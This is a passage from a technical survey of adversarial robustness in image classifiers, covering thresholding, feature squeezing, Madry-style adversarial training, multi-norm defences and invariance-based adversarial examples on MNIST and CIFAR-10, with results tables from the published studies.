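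$$\hat{x} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sgn}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

where *p* is the saturation level. At *p* = 2 nothing changes. At *p* = 8 a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at *p* = 16 it becomes 0.91.

| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Accuracy under PGD, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
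| MNIST, least smoothed | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Smoothing the MNIST digits hardly affected ordinary classification but lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points. Saturating the CIFAR-10 photographs raised accuracy under attack by 36 points. Most of the gap between the two datasets under PGD training could therefore come from their pixel values rather than from photographs being harder to recognise.

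These accuracies come from a single PGD attack, so they are upper bounds. Ding and colleagues found an even larger effect in a separate experiment that used proofs. They trained a network with a method designed for certification and proved that its error on the rounded digits was at most 3.00%. Their best bound for the same method on the original digits was 37.70%.

Ding and colleagues then looked for the cause. Rounded pixels sit at the limits of the allowed range, which leaves the attacker less room, so they let PGD go below 0 and above 1. Accuracy on the rounded digits fell only from 98.1% to 96.1%, and accuracy on the original digits stayed at 95.1%. Rounding also moves the classes further apart, so they tested that explanation by reducing the contrast of the rounded digits until the classes were as close together as in one of the smoothed versions. A network trained on the low-contrast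 digits still had 98.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 89.6% for the smoothed digits. They left the cause as an open question.

Thresholding would explain the second result. Reducing the contrast moved the two pixel values to about 0.105 and 0.895. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can bring them to 0.405 and 0.595, which are still on the correct sides of 0.5, so a network that had learned a cut-off there would lose no accuracy. Smoothing, however, creates intermediate greys that the attacker can push across the cut-off.

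A dataset can be harder to classify than MNIST and still favour thresholding, and an outline-only version of Fashion-MNIST is an example. Ding and colleagues trained one network on the outlines and another on the full clothing pictures. With ordinary training, accuracy was 88.3% on the outlines and 92.7% on the full pictures. With adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was 86.6% on the outlines but only 65.3% on the full pictures.

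### Feature squeezing and two re-tests

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, turned rounding into a detector. Their idea was that simplifying a clean image should barely affect the model's answer, while simplifying an adversarial image should often change it. For MNIST they used two simplified copies. In one they rounded each pixel to 0 or 1, and in the other they replaced each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 block, which removes isolated dots. The detector compares the probabilities *g* that the model gives for the original and each copy:

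$$\text{score}(x) = \max_k \|g(x) - g(s_k(x))\|_1$$

where *s*ₖ(*x*) is the *k*-th simplified copy. The score runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 2, when the model is certain of two different labels. The detector flags any image that scores above 0.0029, a threshold they chose so that about 5% of clean images at most would exceed it.

The first tests used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Rounding alone raised accuracy on the C&W attack's ℓ∞ examples from 0% to 100%, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. Accuracy on the ℓ0 examples stayed at 0%, as the arithmetic of the cut-off would suggest. The median filter corrected some of those, and the combined detector detected 98.15% of the successful adversarial examples, with a false positive rate of 3.98%. The best detectors for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detected about 85%.

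He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining weak defences makes a strong one. They ran the C&W ℓ2 attack and checked after every step whether the current image would still fool the model once rounded. They restarted from several random points to give the search more chances to find such an image. This method needs no gradient through the rounding, but it relies partly on luck.

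The attack still succeeded on every digit when pixel values were rounded to two levels, but the mean ℓ2 change it required rose from 1.38 on the undefended network to 3.86, nearly three times as much. A change of that size is enough to move about 60 pixels from 0 or 1 to the cut-off of 0.5.

He et al. attacked the combined detector using gradients from the original image and the median-filtered copy. They left the rounded copy out of the gradient but included it when checking the final score. Every attack again succeeded, and the mean change rose to 4.76, only 23% more than for rounding alone.

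Their detector used a much looser threshold, 0.3076, taken from an earlier version of feature squeezing. When Xu, Evans and Qi ran the same attack on their own network with the stricter threshold, it succeeded on 68% of digits. They objected that the attack put no limit on pixel changes and often produced suspicious-looking images. When the changes were clipped to an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%.

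That 1% is weak evidence of protection at 0.3, because the attack searches for small ℓ2 changes and tends to change some pixels a lot. The largest change in its successful examples averaged 0.79, so clipping at 0.3 removes much of the change that made them work. An attack designed for the ℓ∞ budget might succeed more often. The arithmetic of the cut-off is a stronger reason to expect some protection.

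Xu, Evans and Qi also tried making the cut-off random, with an average of 0.5. The attack's success rate, with no limit on the size of the changes, fell from 68% to 17%. It rose to 46.5% when the attacker prepared for cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, though the changes became larger.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, changed only the confidence setting κ of the C&W attack and did not tailor the attack to the detector. At κ = 40, the wrong label's logit must exceed every other logit by at least 40. An example with such a large lead can keep its wrong label after rounding and smoothing, so the detector measures almost no difference between the model's outputs on the example and on its two altered copies. The original evaluation of feature squeezing had used κ = 10.

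Sharma and Chen tested 100 digits with the same network and threshold as Xu, Evans and Qi. They also used EAD, a variant of the C&W attack that adds a penalty on the ℓ1 norm.

| Untargeted attack on the MNIST detector | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, looser threshold | 100% | 4.76 |
| Same attack, run by Xu, Evans and Qi, stricter threshold | 68% | 2.80 |
| C&W, κ = 10 (Sharma and Chen) | 0% | – |
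| C&W, κ = 40 | 87% | 3.59 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 24% | 2.29 |
| EAD, κ = 40 | 97% | 3.80 |

A detector caught every C&W example at one setting but missed 87% of them at another. Sharma and Chen describe the distortion as minimal, but Carlini and Wagner considered similar ℓ2 distances on MNIST large enough for people to start noticing.

These attacks don't refute the narrower claim about ℓ∞ robustness at 0.3, because the largest pixel change averaged 0.83 for C&W and 0.97 for EAD at κ = 40. Iterative FGSM, which does work within an ℓ∞ budget, reached 100% success only at 0.9, where the digits were clearly distorted. On CIFAR-10 it reached 100% at 0.07. Feature squeezing failed as a general detector on both datasets, but on MNIST it made ℓ∞ attacks much harder.

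### Sixteen levels instead of two

In *Evasion Attacks*, a study written for teaching, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small MNIST network to 98.63% clean accuracy. PGD with 20 steps at ε = 0.15 reduced its accuracy to 32.47%. Rounding each pixel in the same adversarial images to one of 16 levels raised accuracy to 46.56%.

Across five random seeds, the gain stayed between 14.08 and 14.60 points, and the undefended accuracy under PGD varied by less than 0.2 points. The attack's random starting points therefore do not explain the gain. However, all five runs attacked the same kind of fixed target, so they do not show how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about the rounding.

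Sixteen evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1 are 1/15, or about 0.067, apart. A change of 0.15 is two and a quarter times that gap, so rounding cannot erase it. If the attack raises a blank pixel from 0 to 0.15, rounding moves it to 0.133, and if it lowers a solid ink pixel from 1 to 0.85, rounding moves it to 0.867. About 89% of the change remains, so the defence has in effect reduced the budget from 0.15 to 0.133 for these pixels.

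That small reduction may be enough to explain the result. Without rounding, the network had 75.14% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.10 and 32.47% at 0.15. Linear interpolation gives about 47% at 0.133, close to the measured 46.56%. The match may be partly luck, since accuracy doesn't fall linearly and not every pixel moves by the full budget.

By the same arithmetic, the benefit would disappear at a slightly larger budget. A blank pixel raised to 0.17 is closer to 0.2 than to 0.133, so rounding would make the attacker's change larger. With two levels, the defence would remove either change completely.

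The images in this test were fixed before the defence was applied, so the 46.56% is the accuracy on one set of images and an upper bound on accuracy under an attack that accounts for the rounding. Such an attack would focus on grey pixels. A pixel at 0.42 rounds to 0.4, but raising it by 0.15 makes it round to 0.6, which changes the network's input by 0.2. PGD with the straight-through estimator could search for such pixels.

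He and colleagues had already tested rounding to 16 levels against an attacker who knew about the rounding. On their MNIST network, the attack succeeded on every digit with a mean ℓ2 change of 1.39, compared with 1.38 without rounding. This suggests that 16 levels offer almost no protection, although the figures are for a different network and norm and so don't give an accuracy at ε = 0.15. Hummel and colleagues present their own result only as an illustration and warn against treating it as evidence of strong protection.

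## The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues

Madry and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on adversarial examples, and it learned the cut-offs that a person rounding MNIST pixels would have to choose. It kept about 89% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the strongest early result on MNIST, and years of public attacks have lowered that figure by less than two points. The network is far weaker against attacks outside the ℓ∞ budget. An attacker who can change individual pixels by any amount needs to change fewer of them to fool it than to fool an undefended network.

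### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on clean images. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that give a low loss on the worst image within the attacker's reach:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here 𝒮 is the set of allowed changes δ, and 𝔼 is the average over images *x* and labels *y*. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss on each image, and training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average of these maximum losses. If this average came close to zero, almost no digit would have an adversarial example within 𝒮.

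At each training step, PGD searches for an image near each training digit that raises the loss, and an ordinary weight update then lowers the loss on the images it found. The update treats those images as fixed, although the attacker's best choice changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this because an update that lowers the loss on the worst image also lowers the maximum loss. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and that the maximum is found exactly, and neither condition holds here. Madry and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and point to their experiments, where the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

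The method is only as good as the attack inside it, because the network never trains on adversarial examples that PGD misses.

The MNIST network has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters and a hidden layer of 1,024 units, and is far larger than the networks that collapsed under the same training. Madry and colleagues trained it against PGD at ε = 0.3, with 40 steps of size 0.01 from a random starting point. After ordinary training, a network of the same design had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM.

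### One network, many figures

Mądry and colleagues then attacked the finished network in several ways, always at ε = 0.3.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | – |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 3.2 points |
| Best transfer attack | 95.4% | 3.4 points |
| PGD using the C&W penalty, 40 steps | 94.0% | 4.8 points |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 5.6 points |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | 7.0 points |
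| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | 8.4 points |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | 9.5 points |

The network is the same in every row, yet the accuracy drop triples between FGSM and the longest PGD run. A new defence that scores 95% under FGSM does slightly worse than this network, which scores 95.6% under the same attack, but it would seem almost six points better if someone compared it with the published 89.3%.

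Forty steps of 0.01 leave a pixel little room to change direction, so longer runs find more adversarial examples. Restarts helped more than extra steps. With twenty restarts, the 40-step attack fooled the network on 280 more of the 10,000 digits than a single run did. PGD's final losses cluster tightly from one start to the next, so a small difference in loss can evidently decide whether the label changes.

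These results show none of the usual signs of gradient masking. PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM did, and every version of white-box PGD reduced it more than any transfer attack. Accuracy also fell sharply once the budget rose a little above 0.3.

### Years of public attacks

In June 2017, Madry, Makelov and colleagues opened *mnist challenge* (2017), inviting anyone to attack a network of this kind. They published the design and training code but kept the weights secret, so entrants had to rely on transfer attacks. They also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file so people could later check that nobody had swapped the network. The best transfer attack came from AdvGAN, a network that generates adversarial examples, and reduced the target's accuracy to 92.76%.

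The organisers released the weights in October 2017 and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks. In its first entries, the network's accuracy was 92.52% under 100-step PGD and 89.62% with 50 restarts. Other researchers then submitted a dozen better attacks. The lowest accuracy on the board is 88.00%, from the Guided Local Attack in August 2021. The organisers stopped taking entries in May 2022.

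The best of these attacks fooled the network on 162 more digits than PGD with 50 restarts. The last two records beat the previous ones by two and four digits, respectively. The 88.00% figure is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack, so it could still fall, and pooling the successes of all the entries might lower it slightly. But many people tried to break this network, and their gains shrank almost to nothing, which is much better evidence of robustness than one failed attack by a defence's own inventors.

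The leaderboard also shows that an attack's strength carries over poorly from one network to another. DAA, which did badly against an undefended network at a budget of 0.09, held the record against this network in August 2018. In January 2020, Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 88.25%, lower than PGD managed with 50 restarts. This weakly suggests that gradients are an imperfect guide on this network, even within the ℓ∞ budget.

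*AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines Square Attack, two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Its settings are fixed, so a tester has nothing to tune. It reduces the challenge network's accuracy to 88.50%, half a percentage point above the lowest on the leaderboard.

Their list for MNIST at ε = 0.3 gives the accuracy reported for ten networks in earlier tests. It includes the challenge network and defences by Gowal, Atzmon, Jang, Wong and Taghanaki and their respective colleagues.

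| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported under attack | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal (2020) | 99.26% | 96.38% | 96.34% |
| Atzmon (2019) | 99.35% | 97.35% | 90.85% |
| Mądry | 98.53% | 89.62% | 88.50% |
| Jang (2019) | 98.47% | 94.61% | 87.99% |
| Wong (2020) | 98.50% | 88.77% | 82.93% |
| Taghanaki (2019) | 98.86% | 64.25% | 0.00% |

Jang's defence had a reported accuracy five points higher than Mądry's, but its accuracy was half a point lower when both were re-evaluated. Atzmon's had the highest reported accuracy of all ten and lost 6.5 points. Some of the reported figures come from part of the test set or from another copy of the model, so a stronger attack may not explain every difference. The accuracy of Gowal's network hardly changed and is almost eight points higher than that of Mądry's 2017 network. Adversarial training in its original form is therefore no longer the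 best defence on MNIST for this budget, but its reported accuracy was much closer to its re-evaluated accuracy than was the case for most of its rivals.

### The same method on photographs

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a much larger network and a budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps.

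The method clearly helps on photographs, since the same network after ordinary training was only 3.5% accurate under the 20-step attack. The result has also held up fairly well, with Croce and Hein measuring 44.04% accuracy under attack on the published CIFAR-10 network. But accuracy under attack drops by 41.5 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.5 on MNIST, where the allowed perturbation is ten times as large. Training against PGD also lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and only 0.4 on MNIST.

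Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory, although the MNIST figures alone might suggest that adversarial training nearly solves the problem. Ding and colleagues made digits greyer and photographs starker, and their experiments suggest that pixel values account for much of the gap between the results on the two datasets.

### Three filters out of 32

The MNIST network is small enough for a person to inspect most of its weights. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three had only one nonzero weight, so it acted on each pixel separately, as a one-sided threshold.

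Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the approximate constants for the network from the public challenge:

$$\max(0,\ 0.6\,(x-0.3)), \qquad \max(0,\ 1.34\,(x-0.3)), \qquad \max(0,\ 0.86\,(x-0.7))$$

The network learned these cut-offs in training, and they match the training budget, which lets an attacker raise a blank pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a fully inked one to no less than 0.7.

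The rest of the network had changed too. In the second layer, only the weights connected to those three filters mattered. In the output layer, the constants added to each digit's score differed widely, and a second network trained from other starting weights had a similar pattern. Madry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to fake than others, and that the network learned to predict those digits less readily.

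The cut-offs also explain why accuracy falls suddenly just above ε = 0.3. At a budget of 0.35, an attacker can get a signal through the first two filters at each of the hundreds of blank pixels in an MNIST image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy depends less on such cut-offs and declines smoothly as the budget grows.

### Attacks in other norms

Schott and colleagues tested the released network with a much wider range of attacks. They also tested an undefended network, a network with rounded inputs, and their own model, analysis by synthesis (ABS). For each image, they kept the smallest adversarial change that any attack found. The table gives the median of these changes, which is the size at which half of the images are misclassified, and the accuracy when changes are limited to a fixed size.

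| Model | ℓ∞: median; accuracy at 0.3 | ℓ2: median; accuracy at 1.5 | ℓ0: median; accuracy at 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.08; 0% | 1.1; 8% | 9 pixels; 19% |
| Rounded inputs | 0.34; 64% | 0.9; 3% | 11 pixels; 38% |
| Mądry | 0.34; 88% | 1.4; 35% | 4 pixels; 0% |
| ABS | 0.23; 8% | 2.3; 80% | 22 pixels; 78% |
| ABS with rounded inputs | 0.44; 77% | 1.3; 39% | 36 pixels; 82% |

The 64% accuracy for rounded inputs is well below the 88.6% that *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reported for rounding, also at ε = 0.3. The networks differ, but the earlier test probably also used a weaker attack, which would explain part of the gap. Adversarial training beats rounding by 24 points at ε = 0.3, yet the two have the same median distance. As Schott and colleagues point out, a cut-off at 0.3 favours a network trained for exactly that value. At 0.35, ABS with rounded inputs would have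 been much more accurate than the adversarially trained network.

The ℓ0 result is the worst for adversarial training. Changing only four pixels was enough to cause errors on half of the digits, compared with nine for the undefended network. Schott and colleagues found these changes with their Pointwise Attack, which adds random black and white dots to a digit until the model errs, then restores the changed pixels one at a time, leaving each restored if the error persists. Even without the second stage, a median of 13.5 random dots fooled the adversarially trained network, compared with 44 for the undefended one. The learned filters may be the reason, since a filter with a single weight passes on a stray dot undiluted, while an ordinary filter mixes it with neighbouring pixels.

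In the ℓ2 norm, measured accuracy depends largely on the attack. At a budget of 1.5, the adversarially trained network kept 88% accuracy under an ℓ2 version of PGD and 91% under DeepFool, another gradient-based attack. It kept 37% under the Boundary Attack, the gradient-free attack from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. This attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original digit while keeping it misclassified.

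### A model that redraws the digit

ABS classifies a digit by trying to redraw it. It has ten small generators, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and each turns a short list of numbers *z*, called a code, into an image. To classify an image *x*, ABS searches for the code with which each generator *G*ᵧ comes closest to it, and gives the digit *y* the score

$$s_y(x) = \max_{z}\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_y(z)-x\|_2^2 - D(z)\Big]$$

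where σ is a constant and *D*(*z*) is a penalty for unusual codes. The highest score wins. The search tries 8,000 random codes for each digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.

A small change to *x* can alter the distance to a generated image only slightly, so the scores cannot change abruptly. Schott and colleagues used this to calculate an ℓ2 distance within which each digit is safe, on average 0.69, provided that the search finds the best code. The formula may also explain why ABS is weak in the ℓ∞ norm, because it uses Euclidean distance, in which a change of 0.3 to every pixel is very large.

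Rounding the inputs raises accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget from 8% to 77% but lowers it at the ℓ2 budget from 80% to 39%. Neither version does well in all three norms.

The search inside ABS makes its gradients unavailable, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give it an unfair advantage. They therefore estimated gradients numerically and also designed an attack for ABS that moves the image in small steps towards the best redrawing of a different digit. In the ℓ2 norm, ABS kept 85% accuracy against this attack and 80% against all the attacks combined.

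Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, included ABS in a later comparison but copied its figures instead of attacking it again. They note that the original tests did not restart the attacks, which makes the figures upper bounds. The evidence in both papers therefore comes from the inventors' own tests and is weaker than the evidence for the 2017 network, which outsiders attacked for years. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, ABS reached only 54% clean accuracy.

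### How thresholds hide adversarial examples

Tramèr and Boneh explain why gradient-based attacks work on the adversarially trained network in one norm and fail in others. All three threshold filters output 0 at a blank pixel and continue to do so until the pixel's value exceeds 0.3.

An ℓ2 budget of 2 is enough to turn four blank pixels fully on. PGD has to pick those four from hundreds, but the three strong filters have a gradient of zero at all of them. Raising a pixel slightly has almost no effect, so the gradient doesn't lead PGD to keep raising it past 0.3, where the filters begin to respond. The C&W attack defeated defensive distillation by avoiding the softmax, but here the zero gradients arise in the network's first layer, so the C&W attack gets stuck too.

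With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, blank pixels cannot pass the cut-off, so PGD loses little by ignoring them. It can change the inked pixels, where the filters respond and the gradients are useful. The Boundary Attack and the Pointwise Attack do not need gradients in any norm. They start from a misclassified image that is already past the cut-off and move it back towards the original.

Tramèr and Boneh measured the effect by training their own copies of the network and attacking 1,000 test digits. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, a copy trained on ℓ∞ examples kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD and 78.4% under the C&W attack. The Boundary Attack reduced accuracy to 14.0%, and all the attacks combined reduced it to 11.3%.

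They also trained a copy on ℓ2 examples, and it kept 74.7% accuracy under PGD. Judged by PGD alone, the network trained for a different norm would have seemed more robust. Under all the attacks combined, the network trained on ℓ2 examples kept 71.8% accuracy, more than six times that of the other network.

### Which claims the later tests refute

The main claim, an accuracy of about 89% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, has needed a correction of one or two points but otherwise stands. The conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD has also held up reasonably well on this network, since no attack on the leaderboard beat PGD with 50 restarts by more than 1.6 points.

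In an early version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues wrote that the MNIST network kept quite good accuracy against PGD even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. They withdrew this claim in a later version, noting that perturbations of this size would change the true digit. They also added a test with the Boundary Attack, which showed the network to be much more brittle, and named the threshold filters as a possible cause. They still found it somewhat more robust in ℓ2 than an undefended network, and the medians in Schott's test, 1.4 and 1.1 respectively, are consistent with this.

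The ℓ0 results and rotations both lie outside the paper's threat model, which allows only ℓ∞ changes. Tramèr and Boneh found that a copy of the network trained on ℓ∞ examples had an accuracy of 0.2% when the attacker could choose either an ℓ∞ change or a small rotation and shift. Schott and colleagues describe the original network as overfitted to the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh call that charge somewhat unfair, since the network does exactly what it was trained to do.

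They are right about the main claim. But Madry and colleagues also wrote that training against PGD would protect a network from a range of attacks that "encompasses all current approaches". Read literally, that was false when they wrote it, because attacks that change a few pixels completely, such as JSMA, already existed. The ℓ0 results also count against inferring from the 88% that the network recognises digits roughly as people do. Starting from random noise, Schott and colleagues produced unrecognisable images that the network classified with high confidence.

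### Training against three norms at once

An obvious remedy is to train on adversarial examples in every norm of interest. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this with ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. One trains on all three adversarial versions of each digit, and the other trains only on the version with the highest loss. The last column of the table counts a digit as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack in all three norms.

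| Training examples | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ1, 10 | ℓ2, 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three versions | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Worst of the three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

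A different network does well in each norm. If one network matched the best of them in every norm, and the same digits were hard in each, its accuracy in the last column would be 71.8%. The better of the two combined methods is 19 points less accurate.

Part of the cause is gradient masking during training. Both combined networks learned threshold filters, which help against ℓ∞ examples but hid the gradient from the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that generated the other training examples. The networks therefore trained on weak examples in those norms, and their loss was misleadingly low. Training against a strong attack can thus teach a network to defeat that attack without making it robust. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or using proofs, but both require a lot of computation.

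Robustness under one norm may also inherently conflict with robustness under another. Tramèr and Boneh proved that such a conflict exists on an artificial dataset, where each image has one strong pixel and many weak ones. The strong pixel is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. The weak pixels are noisy, and their means are shifted only slightly towards the label.

Suppose there are 784 weak pixels, each with an average of +0.07 or −0.07, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of their sum gives the right label about 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.14 can make the weak pixels look like the other class, but hardly affects the strong pixel. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong pixel, but doing so uses the whole budget.

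After the ℓ∞ attack, an image of class +1 combines its own strong pixel with weak pixels typical of −1. After the ℓ1 attack, an image of class −1 shows the same combination. A classifier cannot tell the two apart, so gaining accuracy under one attack means losing as much under the other, and its average accuracy over the two attacks is at most 50%. Tramèr and Boneh do not take the theorem as proof that the conflict is inevitable for real digits, which are more complicated.

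Maini and colleagues showed that part of the shortfall was avoidable. Their method, multi steepest descent, trains the network against a single attack that can switch between norms, rather than three separate attacks. At every step, the attack computes one move in each norm and keeps whichever raises the loss most. On MNIST, with the same three budgets, the trained network was 58.4% accurate against all the attacks combined. It also had fewer threshold filters and resisted gradient-free attacks better.

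They also retrained the two earlier methods and measured 34.9% and 42.1%, well below the original 49.9% and 52.4%. These methods were sensitive to training settings. Training on the worst of the three versions exceeded 40% in only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, whereas multi steepest descent exceeded 50% in about 40% of its runs. Nearly all the networks scored above 50% under gradient-based attacks alone, so most of the difference between good and bad runs came from the Pointwise Attack.

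Defending against several norms at once is in one respect harder on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Compared with training on ℓ∞ examples alone, multi steepest descent lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 90.3% to 62.7% on MNIST, but only from 50.7% to 48.0% on CIFAR-10. Thresholds make MNIST easy to defend in the ℓ∞ norm but hinder a defence that must also cover other norms. Tramèr and Boneh therefore argue against abandoning MNIST as a benchmark.

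A network that resists each kind of change separately may not resist mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on both ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts, and its accuracy was 83.8% when the attacker could use only one or the other. When the attacker could combine part of a rotation with part of an ℓ∞ change, accuracy fell to 62.6%.

Recent work on defending against several kinds of attack at once has mostly moved from MNIST to other datasets. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) considers new kinds of attack that appear after a network is trained. A network trained only on ℓ∞ examples had 51.44% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, but 11.9% when the attacker could also use ℓ2 changes, recolouring or small spatial distortions. Further training on ℓ∞ changes and spatial distortions raised the second figure to 41.25%. *S2O* (2026)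 adds a training penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing method for several norms. It reports the best accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks combined, for two sets of limits on the size of the changes. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews such methods and judges that their gains are limited and that larger networks and groups of networks need too much computation for practical use.

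MNIST still appears in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), which tests a theory of how robust accuracy depends on the number of training images and the strength of the signal in them. Training on PGD examples in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ gave lower robust accuracy than training with a single norm. Threshold filters in the earlier convolutional networks defeated attacks like PGD in ℓ1 and ℓ2. If the transformers learned similar thresholds on MNIST, a gradient-free attack could lower their accuracy further.

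## Robust and certified models that ignore real changes to a digit

Robust accuracy counts any change of answer within the perturbation budget as an error, which makes sense only if the altered image still shows the same digit. At the usual MNIST budget of ε = 0.3, an attacker can turn some digits into ones that most people read differently, and a robust model tends to keep its old answer, which is now wrong. A model whose answer provably cannot change within the budget is certain to make this error on such digits.

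### The opposite of an adversarial example

Suppose an image shows the digit 1, with ink pixels at 1 and background pixels at 0. With ε = 0.4, an attacker can add the top bar of a 7 by raising those pixels from 0 to 0.4. A person sees a 7 with a grey bar, but a network that rounds its inputs at 0.5 resets the bar to 0 and still classifies the image as a 1. With ε = 0.3, the bar is fainter but still stands out. The threshold filters in Madry and colleagues' network output 0 for any pixel up to about 0.3, so they remove this bar too.

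To define the two errors, let *O*(*x*) be the label that people give an image, and start from an image *x* that the model *f* classifies correctly. An ordinary adversarial example *x*′ satisfies

$$f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad O(x') = O(x), \qquad \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$$

An invariance-based adversarial example satisfies

$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad O(x') \neq O(x), \qquad \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$$

and people must also be able to read *x*′ as some digit, so a grey smudge does not count. Standard tests never check the condition *O*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*). They assume that it holds for every image within the budget.

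The budget also matters in the second definition, because without it an attacker could replace an 8 with any ordinary digit that the model mistakes for an 8.

### Forty people and a set of altered digits

In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues made images in which the digit had changed but the model's prediction had not, and showed them to people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), by largely the same team, added a larger perturbation budget, hand-made images and a certified model.

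The attack program alters digits without using the model under test. It starts from a random test digit, then rotates training images of other digits by up to 20°, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, slants and resizes them, and searches for a close match. For the ℓ∞ attack, it picks a plausible target, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves every pixel towards that target as far as ε allows.

The ℓ0 attack should change as few pixels as possible, so it needs extra steps. The program groups the differing pixels into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and uses a generator network to pick the result that looks most like a digit. This halved the number of changed pixels, and the successful images differed from the originals by 25.9 pixels on average.

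One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people gave the image the same new label. Everybody agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so careless labelling cannot explain the results.

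| Alteration | Images that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Some of these rates are probably a little high. For the ℓ0 attack, the 2020 paper reports 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 when there were only 100 images. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 successes for ℓ0 and 14 for ℓ∞, although its table has the same 55% and 21%. The higher figures may include every image for which a new label was merely the most common answer.

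In another respect, the rates are too low, because a search for images that people read differently can miss some that exist, just as an attack on a model can. At ε = 0.4, editing by hand succeeded more than twice as often as the program did.

### How often models agreed with the people

Tramèr and his co-authors then ran several models on only the successful images. The table's first column of figures gives ordinary accuracy under attack, and the other three give the share of altered digits for which the model's output matched the new label people gave.

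| Model | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ0 images | Agreement, ε = 0.3 images | Agreement, ε = 0.4 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
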